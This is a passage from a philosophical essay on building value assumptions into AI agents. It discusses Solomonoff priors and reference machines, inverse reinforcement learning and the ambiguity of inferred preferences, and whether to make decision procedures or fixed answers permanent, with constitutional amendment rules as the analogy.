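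Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent has always booked bullfights. Under the "hell" hypothesis, things go on as normal while it books bullfights, but if it ever books anything else, it will get a reward of 0 forever. Leike and Hutter construct a reference machine that gives this hypothesis about 99% of the probability and an ordinary prior the other 1%. Booking a flamenco show is then worth less than 0.01, even if it would bring the highest possible reward in an ordinary world. As long as bullfights are worth more than 0.01, the agent will keep booking them. It will never find out that the threat is empty, because the hell hypothesis and the ordinary prior predict the same results from bullfights.

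The convergence results still hold here, so the agent learns to predict the consequences of its own bookings correctly, but it learns nothing about bookings it never makes. A small constant in the invariance theorem doesn't help much either. Leike and Hutter estimate that, with a threshold of 0.01, the rigged machine needs only 7 extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs. In the other direction, the number of extra bits depends mostly on the length of the descriptions of the ordinary machine and the policy, and "always book the bullfight" has a short description. They also proved that any policy a computer can follow, including doing nothing, is almost optimal for some choice of machine.

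Adding exploration can break the deadlock. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true. An agent that gave the ordinary world a 1% chance would eventually try the flamenco show. But some threats are real, and Leike and Hutter warn that another exploring agent has to take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Someone who thinks irreversible losses are especially bad will want less exploration than someone who thinks missed opportunities are just as bad, so choosing how much to explore also requires a decision about values.

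### The search for a natural machine

Most people would say the machine that prints a million coin tosses on the input 0 is rigged. If one machine were uniquely natural, the designer could use it without taking a philosophical side. Müller tried to define naturalness by how hard it is for machines to imitate one another. His rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one after reading a single bit, but the ordinary one needs about a million bits to imitate the rigged one. He imagined a random walk that moves between machines as each reads random bits and starts to imitate another. If the walk spent a stable share of its time at each machine in the long run, that share would measure how natural the machine was.

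No such shares exist, because Müller found an endless series of machines in which each is a slightly modified copy of the one before and is very likely to imitate the next. A walk that starts at the first machine has at least a 28% chance of following the series forever. He could get stable shares by allowing only some machines, but then somebody has to choose which ones. He also gives a more general reason to expect every such attempt to fail. Before a computer can describe the world, someone has to encode the world as strings of bits, and there are many ways to do that. For any supposedly natural set of machines, one can relabel the outputs and get another set with an equally good claim to being natural. Goodman's "grue" and "bleen" are a relabelling of this kind.

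Averaging over machines doesn't avoid the choice of reference machine. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) puts a prior over all universal machines and proves that this yields the same class of priors as choosing a single machine. The designer who spread her credence over every rule she took seriously had the same difficulty, because the result depended on how she spread it.

People could agree on a machine. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) recommends a "Schelling point", an obvious choice on which everyone can settle, and argues that the specific choice then matters little if it keeps the constants small. That seems right for proving theorems. But unlike a choice of units, the choice of machine can change predictions. In the example with machines U and V, an agreement to use U would have sent the first nine customers to bullfights. Small constants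 can also have large effects. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) considers a predictor trained with one machine's prior and tested with another's. The performance guarantee keeps its form, but the term for training error grows by a factor of 4ᶜ, which is more than a million when the constant *c* is 10.

### What plays the part of the prior in neural networks

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) argue in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* that a neural network's architecture supplies a prior, even though nobody gives the network an explicit list of programs with weights. A function's prior is the probability that the network computes that function when all its parameters are set at random.

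The 2023 preprint *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* describes experiments with functions that answer yes or no to each of 128 inputs. There are 2¹²⁸ such functions, and most have no pattern. The researchers sampled random network parameters 100 million times and found that a function's probability fell roughly exponentially with its complexity, as measured by a standard compression method. They then trained networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. The networks did well when the true function was simple, while a learner that picked at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions that fit the training data did no better than chance. An engineer can change this prior preference for simplicity, even unknowingly, by changing the spread of the initial random parameters. In one type of network, a wider spread weakened the preference, and the networks made many more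 mistakes on simple functions.

Later papers suggest that biases toward simplicity are common but not inevitable. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that the ordinary practice of keeping a network's weights small is already a strong prior for short programs. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes other researchers' work on networks designed to be biased toward complex functions. It also cites work showing that Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, are so strongly biased toward simplicity that they can fail to learn from noisy data.

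Sterkenburg accepts that results like Mingard and colleagues' may be significant, but he objects to treating the networks' bias as an approximation to Solomonoff's, because any method a computer can run counts as an approximation under some choice of machine. He thinks it is more useful to ask which kinds of data a network's bias suits. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) similarly argues that the name "Occam's razor" makes a special assumption look like a general principle. Small weights are simple only under a particular way of writing the network down, so "the choice of language is part of the inductive bias."

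*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) is more reassuring. It recommends a very flexible set of hypotheses with *soft* biases, which favor some solutions without excluding any. Enough data can overcome a soft bias, so it leaves more room for revision than a hard one. But it still affects which solution a network learns when the data fit several. Suppose all the bookings in a travel agent's training data fit both "give customers what they ask for" and "give customers what they ask for unless an animal would suffer", because none of them involved animals. A network biased toward short rules might learn the first. If it had already learned from other text to treat cruelty as a basic category, the exception might add very little to the rule's length, and the network might learn the second. Engineers would have to test the network to find out which rule it had learned.

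Language models also make inferences from what they read while running, and the evidence that they prefer simpler explanations when doing so is mixed. *In-Context Occam's Razor* (2025) found that GPT-4, given examples that fit two logical rules, applied the simpler rule to new cases. In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025), Sun and Saparov found that models could explain observations in simple settings but struggled to find the simplest correct explanations in complicated ones. An agent's prior about bulls may therefore depend on whether it learned about them in training or is reading about them now.

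### When a technical assumption becomes a commitment

Not every prior is a philosophical commitment. If the travel agent has to estimate how often hotels in Seville overbook, data from a few hundred bookings will outweigh almost any sensible prior, and no view of ethics gives a reason to prefer one. The choice of reference machine is then a technical assumption. It becomes a philosophical commitment when the evidence the agent will have before it acts can't remove the difference between priors, that difference changes what the agent does, and people on opposite sides of a disputed question would have reason to choose differently.

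By this test, the same prior can be a commitment at one time and not at another. In the example with U and V, the choice of machine matters for the first nine studies and hardly at all after twenty. The designer could compare bookings under several priors, as she could with revision rules, but she has to include priors that people with opposing views find reasonable. Three priors from the same engineering team may agree only because the team shares the same views.

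Researchers who work with these machines have a stricter way to avoid the problem. In *Realism about the external world* (2026), a theory based on Solomonoff's method counts as predicting something only if the result is the same on every universal machine. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025) notes that most results about the complexity of strings hold only up to a constant, so the choice of machine usually doesn't matter to them. A theorist can withhold a prediction where the machines disagree, but a travel agent with a customer waiting can't avoid the problem this way, because declining to book is also a choice.

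Moral views are the hardest case because they may not predict any observations. "Only humans count" is short in a language that has a basic word for humans, and "everything that feels counts" is short in one that has a basic word for feeling. If the designer gave more weight to shorter views, her choice of language would favor one of these two, and no study of animals would correct that bias. She could treat people's choices as evidence about which view is right, but she would first need to assume something about how their choices relate to their values.

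## Learning values from behaviour

Suppose the designer does use people's choices as her evidence. The agent would start without knowing what its customers value and infer it from what they book, cancel and complain about. Researchers call this *inverse reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a *reward function*, which gives each action in each situation a number, and searches for behaviour that earns a high total. The inverse method infers the reward function from behaviour. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces it to Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who in 2000 hoped both to model how people and animals learn and to give machines a reward to work towards. A reward function is often shorter than a list of what someone does in every situation, and it can apply to new situations. Engineers have inferred reward functions from expert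 drivers and used them to guide cars in places the experts never drove.

### Assistance games

A robot that sees someone make coffee every morning should learn to bring her coffee without starting to want coffee for itself. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) therefore proposed what researchers now call an *assistance game*. A person and a robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows the reward function. The robot starts with a prior over possible reward functions and has a reason to watch the person and ask questions.

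In one of their examples, a person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52. If she ignored the robot, she would make two paperclips. A robot that assumed she was ignoring it, and initially treated every θ from 0 to 1 as equally likely, would then estimate θ at 0.75 and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. She would do better to make one of each, if the robot took this to mean that she had little preference between them. It would then make 50 of each, worth 50. The robot therefore needs a theory of how she chooses before it can learn from what she makes, because two paperclips mean that θ is above 0.5 if she is ignoring the robot, but above about 0.55 if she is teaching it.

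*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) scaled these games up to building houses in Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. When the assistant built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it removed the other extra blocks. People rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for the human expert. But the researchers first had to choose a model of how people build. Models that simply maximised reward finished about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25%. The chosen model combined planning with imitation of five people's recorded play, and it finished 26%. The researchers could make this comparison because they had given each person a blueprint of the house to build. A travel firm couldn't check a model of its customers this way, because it has no blueprint of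 what they value.

### One purchase and four explanations

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) argues that every method needs some assumption of this kind. It describes a person as a pair (*p*, *R*), where *R* is her reward function and the *planner* *p* turns it into behaviour π, so that *p*(*R*) = π. The planner contains all her reasoning, habits and mistakes. An observer sees only π. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour, such as one that produces the same behaviour whatever the reward is. Observing behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

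Suppose Marta tells her sister on Sunday that she wants to quit smoking, and on Monday she buys a packet of cigarettes.

| Account of Marta | Reward for buying | Reward for walking past | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational smoker | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher reward |
| Perverse non-smoker | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower reward |
| Automaton | 0 | 0 | Buys, whatever the rewards are |
| Would-be quitter | −1 | 0 | Usually takes the higher reward, but gives in to cravings |

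All four accounts predict the purchase and can also explain what she said on Sunday. The rational smoker might have enjoyed pleasing her sister, the perverse non-smoker might have hated it, and the automaton would have said it anyway. But the accounts imply different ways of helping her. A robot that accepted the first would fetch her cigarettes, and one that accepted the second or fourth would keep them out of the house. On the third account she wants nothing, so the robot has no reason to do either.

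The perverse account fits everything Marta does. For any planner *p*, let −*p* be the planner that treats each reward function as *p* would treat its negative. Then −*p* applied to −*R* gives *p*(*R*), which is her actual behaviour. If the robot gives the first two accounts equal probability, the expected reward of a packet is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0. The same holds for everything else she might want, so the robot has no reason to do anything for her. Armstrong and Mindermann add that whatever the robot does, some reward function it can't rule out would make its loss at least half the largest loss possible.

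### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

The usual way around no-free-lunch results is to prefer simple hypotheses, so the robot might choose the simplest pair of planner and reward that fits Marta's behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program. Running the planner on the reward generates her behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour. But a few extra instructions can turn the behaviour into a pair that gives no insight into Marta. One such pair is the automaton. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, with a planner that takes the highest immediate reward. A third reverses both, giving a reward of −1 to whatever she does, with a planner that takes the lowest immediate reward. All three are almost as simple as a pair that fits can be.

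The account most people would give of Marta is probably longer, because it has to specify which of her choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those people would need to include the size of both effects.

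A critic could reply that the shortest program for Marta's behaviour may work by calculating what she wants and where she goes wrong, just as the shortest program for the positions of the planets probably uses laws of motion. The sensible account would then be about as short as the others, perhaps slightly shorter. The objection seems fair, since Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that the sensible account is complex and present the claim as a conjecture. But a change of programming language could reverse a lead of a few instructions. The objection also doesn't affect the perverse version of the sensible account, which needs only two extra minus signs. Even if the critic is right, simplicity gives the robot little reason to hide the cigarettes rather than fetch them.

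### Why more data doesn't help

After enough studies, the agents with reference machines U and V came to agree, except when their hypotheses about the bull predicted the same results. Once spelled out in full, the accounts of Marta are like those hypotheses, because nothing she does is more probable under one than under another. Armstrong and Mindermann even suppose that the robot already knows what she would do in every possible situation, so it can learn nothing more by watching her.

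Other ambiguities are less serious. Doubling all of Marta's rewards doesn't change which things she prefers. If she often walks to a café, the robot may not know whether she wants the coffee or the internet, but it can watch what she does when the internet is down.

Physicists also meet rival theories that predict the same observations, but an engineer can usually ignore the difference because both theories lead to the same bridge design. The accounts of Marta predict the same behaviour but differ on what would be good for her, which is what an assistant most needs to know. Armstrong and Mindermann see this as a case of Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions, which they call *normative assumptions*. For the travel agent's designer, "people mostly choose what they value" would be one such assumption, a meta-level commitment that no amount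 of booking data can correct.

### Asking her, or looking inside

The robot could ask Marta, but her answer is more evidence only if it assumes that she is sincere and understands herself, and people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions. Asking also leaves gaps when people misunderstand what they are judging. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) shows that an AI may be unable to recover a person's true objective even if it knows both her feedback and how she forms her beliefs. For example, if a customer believes that every bullfight ticket includes dinner and rates the package at 10, the AI could know all this and still not know whether she would enjoy the bullfight without the dinner.

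A researcher could instead train a system on people whose goals are already known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach with simulated robot arms. In one task, the goal was to pick up an object and place it at a target, but the demonstrator only reached towards the target without picking anything up. On a scale where 0 means no progress and 1 means reaching the target, a robot trained on the inferred rewards scored 0.82, compared with 0.90 for one trained on the true rewards. Standard imitation methods made no progress. On a simpler task, the system even learned from arms that consistently reached for the wrong place, provided that it could work out the right place from the wrong one. Such a system can learn from a perverse planner because its training data include the true rewards. But as Schwarzer and colleagues acknowledge, the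 method replaces an assumption about behaviour with the assumption that someone can supply those rewards. For robot arms, the simulator supplies them. For Marta, someone would have to decide whether she really wanted the cigarettes, and any new people would have to make mistakes in the same ways as the people the system learned from.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) weakens a different assumption that earlier methods mostly made, that a person's way of choosing stays fixed. It allows for someone who is still learning what to do. That would help with a tourist who books badly at first and improves. It helps less with Marta, because a smoker's habit can grow stronger with practice without bringing her any closer to what she values.

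Brain data might distinguish between explanations that fit the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with a very strong hand and calling a bet from Bob, who has been betting confidently. She may want his money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and expect to lose because he seems so confident. If Alice were a program, we could read its code to see whether it calculated the odds from the cards or from Bob's manner. But this works only if the labels in the program mean what they appear to mean, and brains have no labels. A scan of Marta might show one process that drives her to buy cigarettes and another that makes her regret it, but someone would still have to decide which of them, if either, counts as what she wants.

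### Borrowing human judgement

People interpret behaviour this way every day. Most of Marta's friends would say she wants to quit, though they have seen only her behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore conclude that people must share normative assumptions that they didn't learn from observation alone. An AI could use the same assumptions. That seems the most promising reply in the case of smoking, but people agree less in other cases. In a 1984 study that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour.

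The disagreement can also follow the same lines as the moral dispute the designer wants to stay out of. Suppose a customer says he loves animals but books a bullfight every summer. An opponent of bullfighting may think he means what he says and goes to please his friends. A supporter may think the bookings show what he really values and he says he loves animals just to be polite. If the agent learns *w*, the weight of animal suffering, from customers like him, *w* will be higher under the first reading than under the second.

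Language models may have absorbed human assumptions from human writing. In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) compared models such as GPT-4o with a large dataset of human decisions. The models expected people to be more rational than they are, but their inferences from another person's choices correlated highly with the ones people make. People also tend to expect others to act rationally, so the models had apparently learned how people interpret behaviour better than how people behave. Slightly newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, made a similar error in a game of guessing what numbers other players will choose, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds*. The much more capable models that have since replaced all of these may predict people better, but that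 wouldn't settle what Marta wants, because all four accounts already predict her perfectly. A designer who relies on a model's interpretation of behaviour is trusting the common human one, along with any tendency to treat a purchase as proof of a preference.

The choice of base model can matter too. A *reward model* is a language model trained on people's comparisons to score outputs. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) had such models score one-word answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Of two reward models that the same developer had trained on the same comparisons, the one built on Google's Gemma preferred "Love" and the one built on Meta's Llama preferred "Freedom". In the researchers' own training runs, removing most of the difference between these two families took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and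 models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both.

More data did at least narrow that gap, as it would with an ordinary prior. The same training runs contained another assumption that data can't touch. They used the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers A to B is

1/(1 + *e*^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B))),

where *r*_A and *r*_B are the rewards of A and B. If people choose A 73% of the time, *r*_A must be about 1 higher than *r*_B. But perverse raters, who tend to choose whatever they value less, would also choose A 73% of the time if *r*_A were 1 lower. A million further comparisons would measure the 73% more precisely and leave the sign to the designer's assumption. Hardly anyone thinks raters are perverse in general. The assumption becomes controversial when many raters make the same mistake, for instance by preferring flattery to honest advice they would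 value more.

### Economic theory or convenient notation?

Smart and colleagues found that most alignment papers use preferences as a proxy for values, and they trace this to economics. For their review, published in August 2026, they started with four highly cited papers on training models from human feedback and collected 576 papers that cited them. They kept the 94 in which value alignment was a central concern. Two annotators answered thirteen questions about each paper. The annotators judged that 87% of the papers used utility maximisation, 90% treated values as measurable and 53% treated them as static. Smart and colleagues conclude that the field has adopted a theory of value from rational choice economics, in which values belong to individuals, stay fixed and reduce to a single quantity.

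The percentages are less reliable than they look. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that utility maximisation is built into training from human feedback, so a search that starts from four papers on that method will find many papers that use utility maximisation. Annotators agreed 84% of the time about whether a paper used utility maximisation, but two people who each answered yes to a random 87% of papers would agree about 77% of the time. Annotators agreed only 51% of the time on whether a paper treated values as static or dynamic.

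Using a utility function doesn't by itself commit a researcher to anything. As Armstrong and Mindermann's argument shows, a utility function can be written to fit any behaviour, so using one is just a choice of notation. For example, a reward of 1 for whatever Marta does and 0 for everything else makes her a perfect maximiser, and the same method works for a saint, a drunk or a falling stone.

Learning values from behaviour becomes a philosophical commitment when researchers restrict which rewards they allow. They commonly require the reward to stay the same over time. A robot that assumes this has to treat either Marta's promise on Sunday or her purchase on Monday as a mistake or a pretence. A robot that allows for change can accept that she wanted to quit and then stopped wanting to. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) argues that values change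 with experience, and that people often compromise on a value for a while and return to it later.

Another restriction is that every pair of options must have a definite ranking. Suppose a customer can't say whether the bullfight or the flamenco show is better, and still can't after the bullring offers her one euro off. If a single number measured how good each evening was for her, and the two were exactly equal before the discount, the discount would make the bullfight better. Some philosophers think values such as art and mercy really are incomparable in this way, and so have reason to reject the single number. The thick models of value that Edelman and colleagues propose would at least let the agent record what she cares about in each evening.

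The review therefore shows that the notation is common, but the 87% figure doesn't measure how many papers add restrictions like these. The widespread use of preferences as a proxy for values is better evidence of a commitment, because it concerns how researchers interpret people's choices. Some researchers claim very little. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", one of the four starting papers, describes its method as matching GPT-3 to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly its labelers and researchers, and not to human values more broadly. That describes the data accurately, but a system trained this way still acts as if those preferences were the right ones to satisfy. If it learned from Marta's purchases in the same way, it would keep offering her cigarettes, whatever its designers had said about values.

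## Making procedures permanent or making answers permanent

However much the agent learns from its customers, it keeps some rule for interpreting what they do, and no booking can change that rule. Other designs also had a fixed part, such as a prior, a measure of options or a way of combining theories. In most cases the fixed part was a rule for reaching answers rather than an answer about bulls. If the designer has to make something permanent, such a rule may look like the better choice, because she could fix how the agent settles moral questions and still leave every answer open.

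### Why procedures look safer

MacAskill defends a similar preference in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), his book on how present choices could shape the very long run. He would most like to remove the risk of lock-in altogether, but if some values are going to guide the future permanently, he wants them to be "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023) quotes and criticises this passage. A review in Prospect agrees with MacAskill that society should concentrate on "meta-values" such as reason, reflection and empathy, and shouldn't commit entirely to one political, sexual or religious morality.

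People who disagree about answers can often agree about procedures. A vegan and a bullfighting enthusiast on the firm's ethics board might both accept that the board should hear from vets, publish its reasons and vote once a year. A procedure can also correct mistakes. Yudkowsky complained in 2004 that people kept proposing a few great moral principles for AI without asking what would happen if they had chosen the wrong ones. Even good principles would leave things out. If human psychology contains hundreds of drives and an AI serves only ten of them, it might keep people safe but leave them less free.

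Fixed answers also go out of date. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) points out that Germany's 1871 constitution devoted 11 of its 78 articles to details of the railway and telegraph systems.

People agree on procedures most easily, though, when they can't predict the results. At the 1787 convention that drafted the United States Constitution, giving each state the same number of senators would clearly help the small states, so the delegates fought over that rule as hard as over any policy. The vegan may likewise stop supporting an annual vote once she learns that three of the five board members grew up around bullfighting and are likely to vote against her.

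### A model with ten questions

Suppose the agent will face ten moral questions. The designer can fix all ten answers, each with an independent 0.8 chance of being right, or she can fix one procedure. The procedure has a 0.8 chance of being sound, in which case it gets each question right 95% of the time. If it is unsound, it gets each right only 30% of the time. On average, the procedure gets 0.8 × 9.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 8.2 questions right.

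| Result | Ten fixed answers | One fixed procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Average number right | 8 | 8.2 |
| All ten right | 11% | 48% |
| At least eight right | 68% | 79% |
| At least seven right | 88% | 80% |
| At most four right | 0.6% | 17% |

If every right answer is worth the same, the procedure is slightly better. Someone who thinks a single serious mistake would ruin most of the future's value should strongly prefer the procedure, because it is more than four times as likely to answer every question correctly. Someone who mainly wants to avoid disaster should prefer the fixed answers, because the procedure is about 27 times as likely to get six or more questions wrong. The weaker principle that Tarsney leans towards permits either choice, because the procedure is more likely to get at least eight right but less likely to get at least seven right.

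The fixed answers look safe mostly because their errors are assumed to be independent, which is unlikely if they all come from one designer with one upbringing and one favourite theory. Suppose there is a 20% chance that she has a blind spot. Each answer has a 40% chance of being right if she has one and a 90% chance if she doesn't. Each answer still has an 80% chance of being right overall, but the chance that at most four are right rises from 0.6% to about 13%. Taking the answers from different people who use different methods would restore some of the independence, but the agent might then act on answers that make little sense together.

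### When an answer counts against a procedure

The comparison also leaves out what people might notice later. Carlsmith asks why someone's attitudes about procedures should outrank their other attitudes. Suppose a man wants a colleague to suffer and also wants to be rid of that desire. Many accounts of idealisation keep the second desire and remove the first, but both are desires, and it isn't obvious why the higher-level one should take priority. Similarly, if your preferred method of reflection implies that you should give up something you cherish, you could give it up or conclude that the method is flawed.

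The ten-question model shows how strong this reason can be. Suppose the designer is certain that setting a bull on fire to amuse one customer would be wrong, and the procedure approves the booking. The chance that a procedure is unsound and makes this mistake is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, while the chance that it is sound and makes it is 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04. Her confidence that the procedure is unsound should therefore rise from 20% to 78%. She should expect it to get only 44% of the remaining questions right, far fewer than she would by answering them herself. If she has already made the procedure permanent, she can't act on this discovery.

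A defender of permanent procedures could reply that people in the past were just as certain that slavery was natural, and that a procedure is useful because it can overrule such certainty. If the designer is 80% sure of her answer to a yes-or-no question and the procedure gives the opposite answer, the chance that the procedure is unsound rises to only about 40%. How much such a conflict should count against the procedure depends on how sure anyone is entitled to be about ethics, and people disagree about that too.

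Testing a procedure before making it permanent would help. An unsound procedure has only a 2.7% chance of getting three test questions right, so if a procedure passes all three, the chance that it is unsound falls from 20% to below 1%. But the designer needs test questions whose answers she already knows, and those are mostly questions on which nearly everyone agrees. A procedure that ignores animals could pass every test about how to treat people. This is one reason a flawed procedure is harder to notice than a flawed answer. A line of code that gives bulls no weight is likely to attract complaints, but a flaw in the procedure may go unnoticed until it has affected many questions.

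### Rules that block their own removal

Yudkowsky noticed another danger while revising his proposal for extrapolated volition. He had suggested rules that would usually produce something like a political compromise. He later preferred that people have to compromise over rules but not over "meta-rules", the rules for making rules. Compromise is itself a meta-rule, and people would hardly ever get rid of it if they had to compromise on how to do so.

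Suppose the ethics board settles every dispute, including disputes about its own methods, by splitting the difference. Most members want to stop using this method, but a few want to use it for every question. The board splits the difference and keeps the method for half of its questions. If both sides make the same demands next year, the board will again settle on half. Even if the defenders ask only to keep what they have, the share falls to a quarter, then an eighth, but never reaches zero.

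The United States began with a rule of this kind. Under the Articles of Confederation, its first constitution, an amendment needed the approval of Congress and every state legislature. The South Carolina delegate Charles Pinckney complained that measures had failed after eleven or twelve of the thirteen states had agreed to them. The framers of the present Constitution ignored the procedure and let the new document take effect once nine states had ratified it. A unanimity rule can be self-stable, in Barberà and Jackson's sense, and still be so bad that people break it.

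Yudkowsky's solution was to let a strong enough agreement completely rewrite the starting procedure. He wanted to avoid irreversible steps at the beginning, but his solution allows one later, because the same agreement could install a procedure that nobody can remove.

### Whether a rule can change itself

Most constitutions contain a clause that sets out how to amend them. The Danish philosopher of law Alf Ross argued that such a clause can't validly amend itself. Suber, in *Self-Application*, reconstructs the argument as a deduction. Suppose the clause requires approval by three quarters of the states, and people use it to adopt a new clause that requires two thirds:

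1. An amendment is valid if and only if three quarters of the states approve it.
2. Three quarters of the states have approved the new clause.
3. The new clause is therefore valid, so an amendment is valid if and only if two thirds of the states approve it.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, which can't happen in a valid deduction from consistent premises. The obvious reply is that the two clauses apply at different times. Ross's defenders answer that the new clause gets its authority from the old one, so the old one must still appear as a premise.

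Ross's own solution was an unwritten, unchangeable rule above the constitution. Under this rule, people must obey the current amending clause until that clause designates a successor, then obey the successor, and so on. In *The Inference and Acceptance Models of Legal Change*, Suber objects that the only evidence for this rule is that Ross's theory requires it. He thinks that laws get their authority from being accepted by the people and officials who live under them, and that these people can accept a change even if it is logically contradictory. Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, reports that 47 of the 50 states have amended their amending clauses. No court has struck down any of these changes. He concludes that law can tolerate paradox but not immutability, and that rules written to be unchangeable therefore tend to fail.

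Ross's unwritten rule closely resembles the interpreter in a self-revising machine, which carries out the current rule until that rule installs another. The machine doesn't have to deduce the new rule from the old one, so the paradox doesn't affect it. But Suber's reassuring conclusion about immutable rules doesn't apply to machines. A court can stop enforcing a clause that nobody accepts any more, whereas a program will keep following its code unless someone can change it or switch it off.

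### What constitutions fix, and for how long

Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law forbids any amendment that affects the country's division into states, their participation in making federal laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. It therefore protects both procedures and answers. Article 1 declares human dignity inviolable, and Article 20 makes Germany a democratic and social federal state. Article 79(3) does not cover the protection of animals, which parliament added to Article 20a in 2002, so two thirds of each chamber could remove that protection but not the protection of human dignity.

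Article V of the United States Constitution normally requires two thirds of both houses of Congress to propose an amendment and three quarters of the states to ratify it. Constitution Annotated's *Amending the Constitution* (2022), an official commentary, explains that the article also protected two clauses from amendment until 1808, one of which stopped Congress from banning the import of slaves. Under another provision, still in force, no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent. Wyoming therefore has as many senators as California, which had about 68 times as many people in the 2020 census. This procedural rule can affect the outcome of close votes.

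Some scholars have suggested that the states could get around the Senate provision by first repealing it and then changing the Senate. The commentary rejects this because a state would still lose its equal vote without consenting. Most German jurists likewise think that parliament couldn't repeal Article 79(3), although the article doesn't explicitly protect itself. A designer who permanently bans certain bookings would also have to protect the ban itself from repeal, and decide whether anyone may repeal that protection.

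Few constitutions last long enough to test such promises. Elkins and colleagues studied 792 constitutional systems adopted since 1789, of which 192 were still in force. The average lifespan was 17 years, half had ended by age 18, and only 19% reached 50. They used each constitution's amendment procedure to estimate how easy it was to amend, and accounted for wars, coups, wealth and ethnic divisions. A constitution one standard deviation easier to amend than average had a 70% chance of reaching 50, compared with 13% for one that was one standard deviation harder to amend.

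They explain this mainly by the ambitions of leaders. A leader who finds the rules intolerable can amend the constitution if that is easy, but may replace it if amendment is difficult. Between 1994 and 2004, the presidents of Argentina, Brazil and Colombia obtained amendments that let them run again. Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Hugo Chávez in Venezuela couldn't get amendments through their legislatures, so they oversaw new constitutions that extended the presidential term. Ginsburg and Melton give a happier example in a paper that The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) describes. Only 14 of about 900 national constitutions had lasted 100 years, and they think Norway's has lasted 200 largely because it is easy to change.

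This is fairly good evidence that a procedure needs changeable answers to last, at least among human beings. It is weaker evidence that such an arrangement is good. Elkins and colleagues count a constitution as surviving if people follow its amendment procedure, however much of it they change. South Korea has overhauled its whole constitution several times by amendment. The Dominican Republic has had 29 constitutions since 1844, but Elkins and colleagues describe its system of government as consistently authoritarian. So a constitution's lifespan doesn't reliably show how much a country's politics have changed.

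Advanced AI might also remove the pressures that make constitutions fail. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-In*, argue that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human intellectual work, could preserve detailed specifications of values and run institutions that pursue them for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Such institutions wouldn't need each new generation of officials to accept the rules. George Mason told the 1787 convention that it was better to provide for amendments than to trust changes "to chance and violence". Under such institutions, people who discovered a terrible mistake might be unable to correct it even by those means.

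### The lock-in paradox

Preventing lock-in may itself require something permanent. *What is value lock in*, a video script based on MacAskill's book, says we have to lock in reason, reflection and empathy to keep our values open to improvement. It calls this a paradox "we're happy to live with".

Suber draws on a distinction from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart that makes the difficulty more precise. A *self-embracing* power can change everything, including itself, so it can also abolish itself. A *continuing* power can change everything except its own ability to make changes. Suppose the travel firm's ethics board has a self-embracing power, and each year there is a 1% chance that it votes to make its current view of bulls permanent. The chance of this happening within a century is about 63%. A continuing power would prevent it, but only because someone had made one rule permanent at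 the start.

MacAskill gives a practical reason for making that rule hard to repeal. If everyone knows that nobody can lock in their values, nobody has to race to do it first, and competitors have less reason to cut back on precautions. A promise that the next government could easily withdraw would provide little reassurance. But a credible promise may need a powerful institution to enforce it, and creating that institution would itself be a major decision. The same problem applies to the long reflection.

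Someone can consistently want one permanent rule in order to prevent many others, so the paradox isn't a contradiction. But such a rule can't be neutral between people who want values to stay open and people who think they have found the right ones. Under a continuing power, a believer who wants to make God's law permanent loses before the debate starts. Many people who favour openness would also like some answers to be permanent. For example, few would object if no future board could let the agent sell slaves.

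### Mixtures

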